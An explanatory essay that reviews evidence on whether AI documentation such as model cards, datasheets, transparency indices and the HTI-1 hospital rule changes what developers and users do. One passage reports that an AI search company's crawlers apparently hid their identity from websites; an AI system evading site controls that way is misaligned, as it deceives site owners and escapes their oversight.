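One explanation for the Ontario result is that teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist calls for. Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance as close to 100%. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted this figure in an editorial reprinted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, a study based on watching operations, found that American teams used the checklist incompletely and that some specialties used it better than others. If a nurse fills in the form after the operation, it can't inform the team's decisions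 and is unlikely to record a failure.

The follow-up in Ontario also lasted only three months, which may be too little time for surgeons to get used to being questioned by nurses. The results are statistically compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so a real benefit is possible. If the small measured difference was real, the checklist prevented about 64 deaths in those three months. But an effect as large as the one in the eight cities, where deaths almost halved, would have been clear in the data.

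Third, the early study may have overstated the gains. It compared each hospital with its own past and had no control group, so anything else that improved at the same time would look like an effect of the checklist. The staff also knew that researchers were watching them, which may have changed how they worked. Some of the hospitals were in poor countries and had more to gain, whereas Ontario's death rate started at less than half the eight-city average.

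A later programme in South Carolina supports the view that careful use of checklists matters. *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes the voluntary twelve-part programme, which was based on changing how surgical teams behave. Among the 14 hospitals that completed it, deaths within 30 days fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while the state's other hospitals did not improve. Hospitals that finish a voluntary programme are probably better managed than those that don't, so the checklist may not explain all of the improvement.

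Scotland's data cover a whole country and many more years. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review, surgical deaths there were 36.6% lower after the checklist than before. The death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing it. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so a general improvement in hospital care is unlikely to explain the drop. However, the checklist was part of a national safety programme that changed other things too.

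Together, the studies suggest that a checklist saves some lives where teams actually use it, and that legally requiring one adds little by itself. This is discouraging for AI documentation, because a checklist is short and read beside the patient, and a technical file of several hundred pages has neither advantage.

### Bank models and the right to object

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, value investments and estimate how much they could lose. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and another regulator issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risk that such a model is wrong or misused. It became the usual reference for model risk in finance and required extensive documentation. Its main idea was "effective challenge", in which people who did not build a model try to find fault with it.

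The regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 but kept this idea. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a challenger needs the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. On the Nimrod, QinetiQ had the expertise and independence, at least formally, but never used them. The safety staff whom Provan and colleagues observed often had expertise but lacked standing.

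The challengers examine the model's design and assumptions, compare its predictions with what later happened, and watch for signs that it is getting worse. They normally do this before the bank first uses the model. If an urgent need prevents this, the bank should tell the people involved about the model's limits, restrict its use or monitor it more closely. Poor results can lead the bank to adjust or rebuild the model. This work may be harder when the bank buys a model, because the seller can refuse to reveal its code, data or methods.

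The 2026 version covers documentation in one short paragraph, which describes documents as useful for keeping work going when staff change and for tracking recommendations, responses and exceptions. Records like these would show a validator's objections and what the developers did about them, as a useful document should.

The new guidance is weaker in other respects. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, so it does not cover a chatbot that advises customers. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists several other documents that the regulators withdrew at the same time, including their 1997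 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

The Federal Reserve attributes the changes to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. It gives no figures on whether banks that challenged their models more rigorously lost less money or turned down fewer creditworthy borrowers. Such figures would be hard to produce, because a bank has no reason to announce that its validators stopped a bad model.

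Failures are more visible. In January 2012, nine months after the regulators issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a new way to measure the risk of a large portfolio of trades. They knew of problems with how the trading office ran the calculation, which involved copying numbers between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the trades look safer than they were. The bank lost about $6 billion on the portfolio that year. Its own investigation, published in 2013, found that the review had not been rigorous enough and that the trading office had pressed for a quick approval. The reviewers were independent and knew of problems before the decision, but they did not use their power to say no. One case can't show how often challenge works, but it shows that a separate review team is not enough if the business can hurry it.

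### Testing more and writing less

The FDA has tried to give companies more time for testing by asking for less documentation. Medical device makers must show that the software running their factories and quality records works for its intended use. Many did this with scripted tests, in which a tester follows written steps and records the result of each one, often with a screenshot. Manufacturers complained that this method didn't suit modern software or frequent updates, and that assembling the evidence took longer than running the tests.

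Under the FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), the amount of testing and evidence a company needs depends on what would happen if the software failed, because the FDA wants the burden to be no greater than the risk requires. Suppose a program orders materials for a production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, a mistake by the program should not reach a patient, and the company can do less testing. If the program also checks them, a mistake could make the device unsafe, so the company has to test more and collect more evidence.

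The FDA accepts unscripted testing for some of this work. Testers may use what they know about past failures to guess where the program will break, or make up new tests as they go. A scripted test checks only what its author thought of, and the author often knows that the software will pass. An experienced tester who is trying to break the program is more likely to find a fault that stops it from being used.

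The disadvantage is a thinner record, so a later engineer or inspector can learn less from it about why the company trusted the software. The risk scale reduces this problem because the most dangerous functions still need the most evidence. But the manufacturer decides which functions are dangerous, and a company that wants less work has a reason to classify a function as low-risk, as the Nimrod team did with H73.

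The FDA expects the change to improve products but offers no measurements of defects or injuries to support this. It first finalised the guidance in September 2025 and replaced that version in February 2026, so results may take years to appear. The guidance also excludes software inside medical devices, so it would not have changed how the maker of the mole app tested for melanoma on dark skin.

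## What do audits find in published model cards and datasheets?

Outsiders rarely see a safety case or a bank's model file unless something has gone wrong. But developers publish model cards online, so researchers can collect thousands of them and count what they contain. Most of these cards are voluntary, so audits of them show what developers document when no law requires it.

### How an audit works

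Auditors first sample model cards, such as a few hundred from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They then write a coding scheme that lists the fields to look for and defines when each one counts as filled. People or software apply the scheme to every card in the sample, and the auditors report the share of cards that fill each field.

Audit results can depend heavily on which cards are sampled and how they are analysed. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found an evaluation section in 15.4% of cards on Hugging Face. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports evaluation metrics in more than 90% of cards on the same site. Liang and colleagues ran a keyword search over 32,111 cards, including many by amateurs, while the later audit graded 100 cards covering a range of model types and sizes. Liang and colleagues also removed tables, where developers often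 put test results, before analysing the text, so 15.4% may be too low.

Reviewing model cards by hand allows finer distinctions but limits how many an audit can cover. For *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), four people checked the cards of 500 models for 39 elements. Even the paper's example of nearly complete documentation, the card for a small language model called DistilGPT2, did not list the settings its developers used in training.

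A filled field shows only that someone wrote something relevant in it. If the seller of the hiring software published a card with the line "accuracy: 91%", an auditor would mark the evaluation field as filled, just as they would for the table on page 212. They would also mark it as filled if the 91% were wrong, because auditors usually read the published text without running the model.

### The 32,111 cards

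Liang and colleagues' study, the usual baseline, found that about 43% of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 had a model card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The average card was 191 words, and the cards of the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
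| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained the model, which helps other engineers reproduce it. They were much less likely to describe how well it worked or where it failed, which someone choosing a model needs to know. Only 27.2% of the limitations sections mentioned a weakness of the model itself, which amounts to about 5% of all cards.

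Evaluation sections tended to give one average for the whole test, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues wanted. Liang and colleagues contrast this with drug trials, where the FDA requires companies to analyse results by sex, race and age.

The share of cards with a limitations section was also falling, by roughly 0.3 percentage points a week after controlling for model type, while the share with a training section rose. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so the decline may reflect new developers writing brief cards rather than experienced developers becoming less candid.

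### The download experiment

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards affect how much people use a model. They picked 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded, each with no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote a detailed card of about 600 words for each model, spending about 40 minutes per card. The team uploaded 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the week after. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, both for these models and for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

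Downloads of the 16 models rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models rose by 2.2%, and those of their comparison group by 2.4%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. But Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads, and downloads of the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that cards raise downloads. The abstract of the journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, does not mention it.

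A firmer result would still be weak evidence about safety, since a card may increase downloads just by explaining how to run the model. If a card disclosed a serious flaw, a safety benefit might appear as fewer downloads, or as the same number by people with more suitable uses. To test for that benefit, researchers would have to record what people used each model for, and whether those with an unsuitable purpose decided against it after reading the card.

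### More cards, but little on risk

Model cards have become more common since 2022. By 2025, 67% of models on Hugging Face had one, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), though the median card had only about 238 words.

Documentation of risks remained rare. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined 456,545 usable models that were on the site in June 2024. Of these models, including those with no card, 15.9% had a documented evaluation and 2.2% had documented risks. About 7% of all models in Liang and colleagues' data, with or without a card, had a limitations section, but the two teams identified such text differently, so the share may not have fallen.

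Chakraborti and colleagues then looked more closely at 7,902 open-source models and found that developers who reported an evaluation were much more likely to document risks too. But among 789 language models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, which ranked models by test scores, those with higher scores were less likely to have documented risks. Developers competing for a ranking have little to gain from listing flaws, though the data can't show that this was their reason.

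*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with what experts think cards should contain. It used 43 requirements, drawn mainly from 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines and three documentation frameworks. Five cards that earlier studies had praised covered 13 of the requirements between them, and five for popular models covered 11. All ten cards described the quality of the data or test results. None discussed design trade-offs or explained where and how the developers had obtained the training data.

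Annex IV will require both, so the usual card may overlap less with the Annex IV file than the aai-institute's guidance page suggests. But the sample is tiny, and one researcher did most of the coding.

Software can now fill gaps in model cards, though not always accurately. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) used a language model to write cards for 48 popular models from their accompanying files and papers. Just over half the cards contained no errors, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. The generated text differed most from the developers' own in sections that require judgement, such as caveats and recommendations.

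Of the 639 model cards with an environmental impact section in Liang and colleagues' study, 85% got it from a tool that builds models and writes part of the card. Liang and colleagues welcomed this, because the tools measured emissions that developers might otherwise have ignored. But a tool can generate a list of caveats without anyone testing the model. Auditors who count completed fields would record an improvement even if the developer had learned nothing.

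### The largest developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models, rather than individual model cards, on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using company reports and anything else the firms had made public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Much of the fall may come from changes in the index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the team made several others stricter. Seven companies submitted a report, down from 14 the year before, and the researchers had to search for information on the other 6. They probably missed some of it at first, since an AI agent they used as a check found more material on 8 to 17 indicators per company.

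Some companies disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model's training in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's transparency score dropped from 60 to 31, though the new criteria may account for part of the drop.

The 2025 results show which kinds of information companies are willing to publish.

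| What the company made public | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Evidence that safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and capability tests | 0 |

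The documents at the top of the table help a company sell its model or defend itself in court. Wan and colleagues point out that terms of use set out who is liable for what, and that publishing risk results could invite lawsuits. This matches the advice that lawyers give after data breaches, but legal risk can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic are obvious targets for lawsuits, yet they were among the four companies that published risk results.

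### Training data and the new European duties

Training data, the subject of datasheets, was among the worst-documented topics in the index. On average, companies met 15% of the indicators on the size, languages, subject matter and availability of their data, and eight of the 13 met none. Only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed. Wan and colleagues attribute some of this secrecy to copyright lawsuits.

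Wan and colleagues expect companies to be more open in later editions because the AI Act requires them to summarize their training content. The 2025 scores can't be used to test that prediction because the requirement had only just begun.

In a rough comparison, companies that signed the Code scored 11.2 points higher on the index on average than those that did not, but the gap shrinks to about 4 points without IBM. Wan and colleagues don't attribute the gap to the Code, which came out halfway through their work. One of the index's leaders also helped write the Code.

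The type of customer a company serves seems to matter more. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, more than twice the score of those that serve both businesses and consumers. Business customers take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products, so they have a reason to ask questions before they buy. This is only suggestive, because the group has just four companies and one of them is IBM.

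### Agents

AI agents carry out tasks such as browsing websites or editing files with little supervision, so a mistake can do harm before anyone notices. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents, using the same 45 fields for each. They found none for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Safety fields made up 18% of all entries but about 60% of the empty ones (135).

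Developers had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and there was no information on outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on the tools and permissions its developer gives it. Yet only five agents lacked a documented compliance standard, such as a security certificate, which corporate buyers often want to see.

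A completed field could also contain very little information. HubSpot, which sells business software, disclosed that its agents had been through a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system. It did not publish the method or the results, so a buyer cannot tell from the disclosure whether the agents passed.

A year earlier, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had also found plenty of information on what agents could do and little on safety in *The AI Agent Index*. The two editions used different criteria, so they can't show a trend. Both relied mainly on public information, and some firms may test thoroughly without publishing anything. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies provided substantive comments.

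### Specific and generic limitations

The limitations section is the clearest example of a field that can be filled in without being useful. The table quotes or paraphrases five sentences that Liang and colleagues collected from real model cards.

| What the developer wrote | What a reader could do |
|---|---|
| The summary may leave out text beyond the first 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) | Split long documents before summarising them |
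| The training data came mainly from biomedicine, so results elsewhere may be poorer | Test the model first, or choose another for legal or financial texts |
| The model may have the same biases as BERT, the older model underneath it | Look up what researchers have found about BERT |
| The developers saw biased predictions about underrepresented populations | Little, without knowing which populations or how often |
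| The model "may not generalize well for all use cases" | Nothing |

The last sentence is true of every model, so it can't lead anyone to choose a different one. The first sentence gives a number that differs between models, and someone with a forty-page report to summarise would act on it. A quick way to judge a limitations section is to ask whether its sentences would still be true in another model's card.

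Specific statements are also the riskiest to publish, for the same reason that the mole app's test report could help the patient's lawyers.

Disclaimers appeared in 11.6% of all limitations sections but in 89.2% of those for the 100 most downloaded models. This looks defensive, since developers with more users have more to fear from misuse, but the popular models' sections were also twice as likely to describe a real weakness. A disclaimer can still be useful, for example if a clinic reads that a model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool" and stops using it for diagnosis.

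### What a thin public record is good for

Completeness audits can show only how many documents might have informed someone. If 17.4% of model cards have a limitations section, the other 82.6% almost certainly told readers little about the model's limits. The audits don't measure how many people read the limitations sections that exist or changed their plans as a result. A law could raise the share to 100% even if firms filled the sections with sentences that fit any model.

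Defenders of published documents can reply that even a short record lets outsiders check a company's claims later. Perplexity, an AI search company, publishes the names its web crawlers use to identify themselves. Staufer and colleagues describe how Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, could compare these names with the traffic it saw, and reported that Perplexity was also using crawlers that hid their identity. Outsiders can also check public promises. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models' weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues cite a study that found 11 of them had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their security measures, in some cases because the researchers had asked.

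This reply is persuasive for claims that could turn out to be false, but nobody can disprove a developer's statement that a model may not suit every use. Outsiders also need enough detail to repeat a test, and IBM was the only company in the index to provide that for its risk results.

The AI Act's files for high-risk systems must hold more detail than almost any published card, but they are confidential, so a researcher could not audit them as Liang and colleagues audited the model cards on Hugging Face. Regulators will have to check whether a file contains a table like the one on page 212 or a paragraph of disclaimers.

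## Do model cards and datasheets change what engineers and users do?

Audits show what developers write, but researchers have to watch people work to find out whether anyone acts on it. A few have done so, mostly in hour-long sessions with a couple of dozen people or fewer. A document could affect the person who writes it, a colleague who builds on the model or data, or an outsider deciding whether to use a model. The best evidence is of effects on engineers who read a datasheet about data they did not collect. There is less evidence that writing a document affects its writer, and almost none that model cards change which model an outsider picks.

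### Engineers who read a datasheet

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave a realistic problem to 23 people who work with machine learning, about a third of them students. A chain of jewellery shops wanted software to find faces in its security footage and recognise repeat thieves and "suspicious behavior". Each participant received 171 photos, described as a sample of the training data. Boyd had chosen them so that about 89% seemed to show white people and 71% men. A system trained on such photos would probably make more mistakes with women and people who aren't white, which could lead to false accusations.

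Boyd picked 11 participants at random to receive a datasheet as well. It disclosed that the photos came mostly from white men and that the people in them might not have agreed to this use. All participants thought aloud while they spent about 25 minutes planning what to do. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal problems.

| When the participant first raised an ethical problem | With a datasheet (11) | Without one (12) |
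|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The participant who never raised a problem was also the only one who did not open the datasheet. But the groups were tiny, and if datasheets made no difference, the datasheet group would still have a lead this large by chance about 15% of the time.

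Four participants suggested finding a different dataset, and all four had the datasheet. If the datasheet made no difference, that would happen only about 4% of the time, but Boyd recorded many kinds of suggestion, so at least one was fairly likely to show an uneven split by chance. A participant without a datasheet went further and considered stopping the project.

The recordings are more informative than the counts. One engineer skimmed the datasheet, joking about not caring, until reading that no one had analysed the effect on the people in the photos. "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," the engineer said. A form that requires an answer can make a writer disclose an embarrassing "no" they would otherwise leave out, though a company's lawyers would probably want to soften it.

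The datasheet could also reassure people. Another engineer took its existence as a sign that others had already discussed the concerns about the data. This is close to the false sense of security that Haddon-Cave saw in military safety cases. The engineer still read the datasheet critically, but a busier one might not have.

Many participants worried about privacy, but only two considered doing anything about it. One engineer who had the datasheet thought that missing a thief would be worse than flagging an innocent shopper, while others thought the reverse. A datasheet cannot settle that disagreement, which is about how much each mistake matters.

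Asking participants about problems took much less effort than giving them a datasheet and worked nearly as well. Everyone without a datasheet named a problem by the end of the interview, and five of them did so once Boyd asked. Boyd suggests that firms could ask their engineers the same question, but not at every meeting, because people would get used to answering "no".

These results probably overstate how much datasheets help. Ten of the 11 engineers opened theirs, but a researcher was watching and they had no deadline. Boyd wrote the datasheet and had no reason to hide the dataset's problems. Boyd also classified participants' comments from recordings that showed who had a datasheet. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and the attention to racial bias in policing may have helped both groups spot the problem.

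### Passing a model to another team

Engineers who build a product around someone else's model usually work from requirements, which are short statements of what each part must do. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, tested whether model cards and datasheets could supply these requirements. They examined ten of each, more than 1,200 sentences in all, and judged on average 83% of the sentences in the cards and 88% in the datasheets relevant to requirements.

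Researchers rewrote the relevant sentences from AI documentation in three standard formats for requirements. Two of the formats, EARS and Rupp's template, captured between 37% and 80% of the relevant sentences, depending on the document. Both are built around what a system "shall" do, so they handle weaknesses badly. The model card for Llama 2, Meta's language model, disclosed that testing had covered only English. An engineer could turn this into "the model shall be tested in multiple languages", but that sets a goal for testing and omits the limitation the card disclosed.

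The third format, Volere, kept everything because it has separate places for risks, assumptions and open issues. Depending on the format, then, a limitation stated clearly in the original card can be lost between two teams. For example, the hiring firm's engineers could record the age result on page 212, and the team that builds the employer's website might still receive a feature list that omits it.

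Peng and colleagues looked for good documents by searching for papers that cited the original proposals for model cards and datasheets. A typical card on Hugging Face would yield far less. The researchers also did the rewriting themselves, so the study shows that the information can be extracted, but not that a product team would extract it or build anything differently.

### Does writing change the writer?

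Gebru and colleagues hoped that a datasheet's questions would make a dataset's creators reflect. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues put some of those questions to 14 practitioners at one large technology company. The practitioners answered without connecting the questions to responsible AI, the usual reason for such forms. They often struggled to judge what their readers would need, and they wanted to automate the work wherever possible.

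This is a small study at one company, and people may think harder about a datasheet for a product they are about to release. But the result weakens the case that writing documentation makes people reflect on their work. A question about how a team collected its data looks like a request for a fact, and most people will supply the fact without thinking further.

In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) checked 132 model documents against 22 questions based on Mitchell and colleagues' proposal. About 35% of the documents discussed ethics or bias, and fewer than 10% supported the discussion with a measurement. Hugging Face calls every model's front page a "model card", but these pages contained about as much information as GitHub pages that never mentioned model cards. Bhat and colleagues concluded that developers need prompting while they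 build the model, because documentation is otherwise an afterthought.

DocML, a tool for writing model cards, adds a panel beside the notebook in which a data scientist writes and runs code. The panel lists the sections of a model card, explains each one, links to good examples, and connects the text to the code it describes. When someone exports a card, the tool points out any empty sections.

They tested DocML on 16 people who had used notebooks and shared at least one model, giving it to a random half. All 16 already knew about the model card proposal, so the test measured the effect of prompting, not the effect of having a card. Each person received a notebook and a poor model card that contradicted the code in three places. One task was to choose between two models and complete the card, and the other was to build a new model and update the card.

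| Outcome | With DocML (8 people) | Without (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Added something about ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Kept the card and the notebook's own notes consistent | 6 | 2 |
| Planted contradictions corrected, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |

Bhat and colleagues emphasise the ethics result. One participant described the sensitive features the model used and how deploying it could affect two groups, and two others noted that it used race and ethnicity. But chance would produce a three-to-nothing split in DocML's favour about 10% of the time. One of the three also could not open DocML until the end of the second task because of a technical fault, so that entry is hardly evidence for the tool.

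The tool did not help people find errors. Both groups missed more than half of the contradictions, even though the instructions encouraged them to improve the card's accuracy. Bhat and colleagues compared the cards people wrote, not the models they chose, so the study can't show whether writing about race led anyone to choose or build a different model. The tasks lasted about 20 minutes each, which left little time to learn a new tool.

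For Hugging Face's *User Studies* (2022), eight people, including engineers, a lawyer and a policy manager, ranked the sections of a model card. They looked at the section on bias, risks and limitations second, and found it one of the hardest to write. The company's card-writing tool now suggests text for that section, based on the cards of widely downloaded models of the same type. Hugging Face reports that this increased the number of cards, but a writer can accept the suggested text without thinking about the model.

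### People choosing a model

Outsiders who use models without having studied machine learning need the most help. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) asked ten experts to look at an ordinary card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. All ten doubted that an untrained analyst would understand the card or know what to do with it. Crisan and colleagues then built a version that let readers type in their own sentences, upload their own data and see results for particular groups of people. It also showed a warning when a group was too small to give a reliable result.

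Twenty analysts who used such models at work but had no degree-level training in the field saw both cards. Eighteen found the interactive card easier to read, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

People gave these opinions to the card's designers. Everyone saw the ordinary card first and then had a demonstration of the new one, which would tend to favour it. Most of Hugging Face's eight respondents, by contrast, felt overwhelmed by an interactive card from Nazneen Rajani, one of Crisan's co-authors. Several suggested keeping it as an extra for advanced readers.

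Crisan and colleagues describe an expert who, during the earlier sessions, thought the model worked well for a particular group but revised that view after seeing how few examples the result was based on. This is a single anecdote about an expert, but it shows the kind of detail that can change a reader's judgement.

Nobody in these sessions had to choose a model and deal with the consequences. Liang and colleagues' download experiment measured real behaviour, but not whether the people who downloaded a model had a suitable use for it. The federal rule on American hospital software comes closer to testing real decisions, because it gave such documents to organisations that were buying software.

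### Regulators and campaigners as readers

*Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, 2024) reports on interviews, held between July and October 2023, with 19 people who try to hold AI companies to account. Six worked in law or regulation and 13 in civil society, such as advocacy groups. Each commented on a completed document from Google, Microsoft or Meta while reading it.

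Participants thought such documents were worth having, but several could not find what they needed to protect anyone. One found only some of the rules in Meta's explanation of how Instagram chooses posts, when the full list would have shown which rules might harm which people. Another objected that a card for face recognition treated accuracy as the main concern: "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." Participants wanted to know who had defined the problem the model was supposed to solve, and how the company's incentives had affected its choices. Very few public documents contain this information.

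They also suspected that companies publish documents mainly for their safest models. The participant who made the remark about Big Brother said that legal departments discourage companies from disclosing a risk because doing so shows they knew about it. Breach lawyers asked for no written report for the same reason. The same participant feared that thin documentation had helped companies release powerful systems faster, much as a completed form lets a building crew start digging. Another participant, reading Microsoft's notes on a tool that detects emotion in text, thought its limitations were so serious that listing them did not justify selling it.

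Interviews like these show what readers want, but they are weak evidence of the documents' effects. Sixteen of the 19 participants were in the United States. Kawakami and colleagues worked for Microsoft at the time, and some people refused to take part in research funded by a technology company. The participants were therefore probably friendlier to the industry than their peers, which makes their criticism more striking.

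A wider review reached a similarly lukewarm conclusion. *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-rights group, covers 37 proposed ways to document AI and 21 papers with evidence about how documentation works in practice. Winecoff and Bogen found "mixed support" for advocates' hopes that documents will inform users, help teams work together on risks, encourage ethical reflection and improve how organisations manage AI. Their group wants stronger oversight of AI and regards documentation as essential to it, so it had no obvious reason to play down good results. Winecoff and Bogen also expect the files required by the AI Act, which are meant for regulators, to lack practical details that deployers need.

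### A better experiment

No randomised trial appears to have tested whether a model card leads people to choose a safer model, or whether writing one catches defects before release. Participants in these studies were not writing or reading legally required documents, and they had no launch deadlines or lawyers editing their text.

A two-stage experiment could test much of this. Researchers would first give professionals test results for hiring software that ranks applicants over fifty-five badly, and ask them to write its model card. They would tell half the writers that only buyers will see the card, and the other half that lawyers suing the company could see it too. If legal risk makes people vague, fewer cards from the second group would state the software's accuracy for older applicants.

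The researchers would then ask people who buy software for their employers to choose between this product and one that is slightly less accurate on average but works equally well for people of every age. They would randomly give each buyer a card written for buyers only, a card written under the threat of a lawsuit, no card, or only one question about whom the software might treat unfairly. The main result would be the share of buyers who choose the flawed product.

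Suppose half of the buyers without a card would choose it, and a good card would cut this to 35%. The researchers would need about 170 buyers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with the 11 or 12 in each of Boyd's groups. At the $125 that Crisan and colleagues paid each analyst, four groups of 170 buyers would cost $85,000.

Some buyers should also face a case in which the flaw doesn't matter, such as a scheme open only to recent graduates in their twenties, so that the more accurate product is the right choice. If a card puts those buyers off too, it is making them wary without helping them choose well.

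This would still be a laboratory test with an invented purchase. A large company could go further by randomly choosing which product teams must complete the file and take it to the manager who approves the release. It could then count how many releases each group delayed or changed, and how many complaints followed. For high-risk uses such as hiring, a company in Europe would have to do this before December 2027, because after that every new system will need a file and there will be no teams without one to compare. The company's lawyers may well object, since the results would include a list of products it released with known flaws.

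## What happened when the United States required model cards for hospital software?

From January 2025, a federal rule required vendors to write model cards for the predictive tools in the record software that most American hospitals use. Some of the people who could read the cards were choosing tools for patient care. In October 2026 the government decided to end the requirement, partly because clinicians rarely looked at the cards.

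### What the rule required

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*.

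ONC finalised the model card rule, called HTI-1, in December 2023. It covered software that learns patterns from training data and uses them to support a decision, for example by predicting which patients will return to hospital within a month. Vendors that chose to offer such tools had to describe each one under 31 headings, which the rule called "source attributes". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the descriptions had to be in plain language and that users had to be able to open them from inside the record software, on the screen or through a link. Vendors also had to manage each tool's risks and keep the descriptions current.

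The rule left a large gap. Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) explains that a hospital's record vendor did not have to provide a model card for a tool the hospital got from another company, even if the tool used the vendor's data and showed its results on the vendor's screens.

HTI-1 also set no minimum accuracy. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the rule left users to judge whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe.

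### A card for a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if staff treat it early. Many hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and warns staff when someone may be developing sepsis. The table groups the main attributes and gives invented entries for such an alert.

| What the vendor had to describe | Invented entry | What a hospital could do |
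|---|---|---|
| Who built the tool and who paid for it | The record vendor, with money from a company that sells sepsis tests | Check whether the alert leads staff to order more of those tests |
| Its output and intended use | A risk score for adults on general wards | Leave it off on the children's ward |
| Known risks and unsuitable uses | Many false alarms in the two days after major surgery | Switch it off for those patients |
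| Training data | Adults at four large city hospitals | Test it on local patients first, if the hospital is small and rural |
| Use of demographic data | Uses age but not race | Compare its accuracy for different groups |
| Validation and performance | Caught 80% of sepsis cases at a fifth hospital and wrongly flagged 10% of other patients | Estimate the number of false alarms |
| Maintenance and monitoring | The vendor checks accuracy once a year | Check more often |

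The performance entry is useful only to someone who does some arithmetic. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients in a hospital develop sepsis. The alert flags 40 of them and 95 of the other 950, so about 30% of its warnings are right. In a hospital where only 20 in 1,000 develop sepsis, it flags 16 of them and 98 others, so only about 14% of its warnings are right. The second hospital might decide not to switch the alert on, expecting that its nurses would soon start ignoring it.

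### How vendors and hospitals responded

For every predictive tool, vendors had to build a screen to the government's specification and keep its contents up to date. They complained about this work before the requirement took effect. *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*, a December 2024 article in Healthcare IT News, describes developers' long-standing concern about the requirement's scope and tight deadlines.

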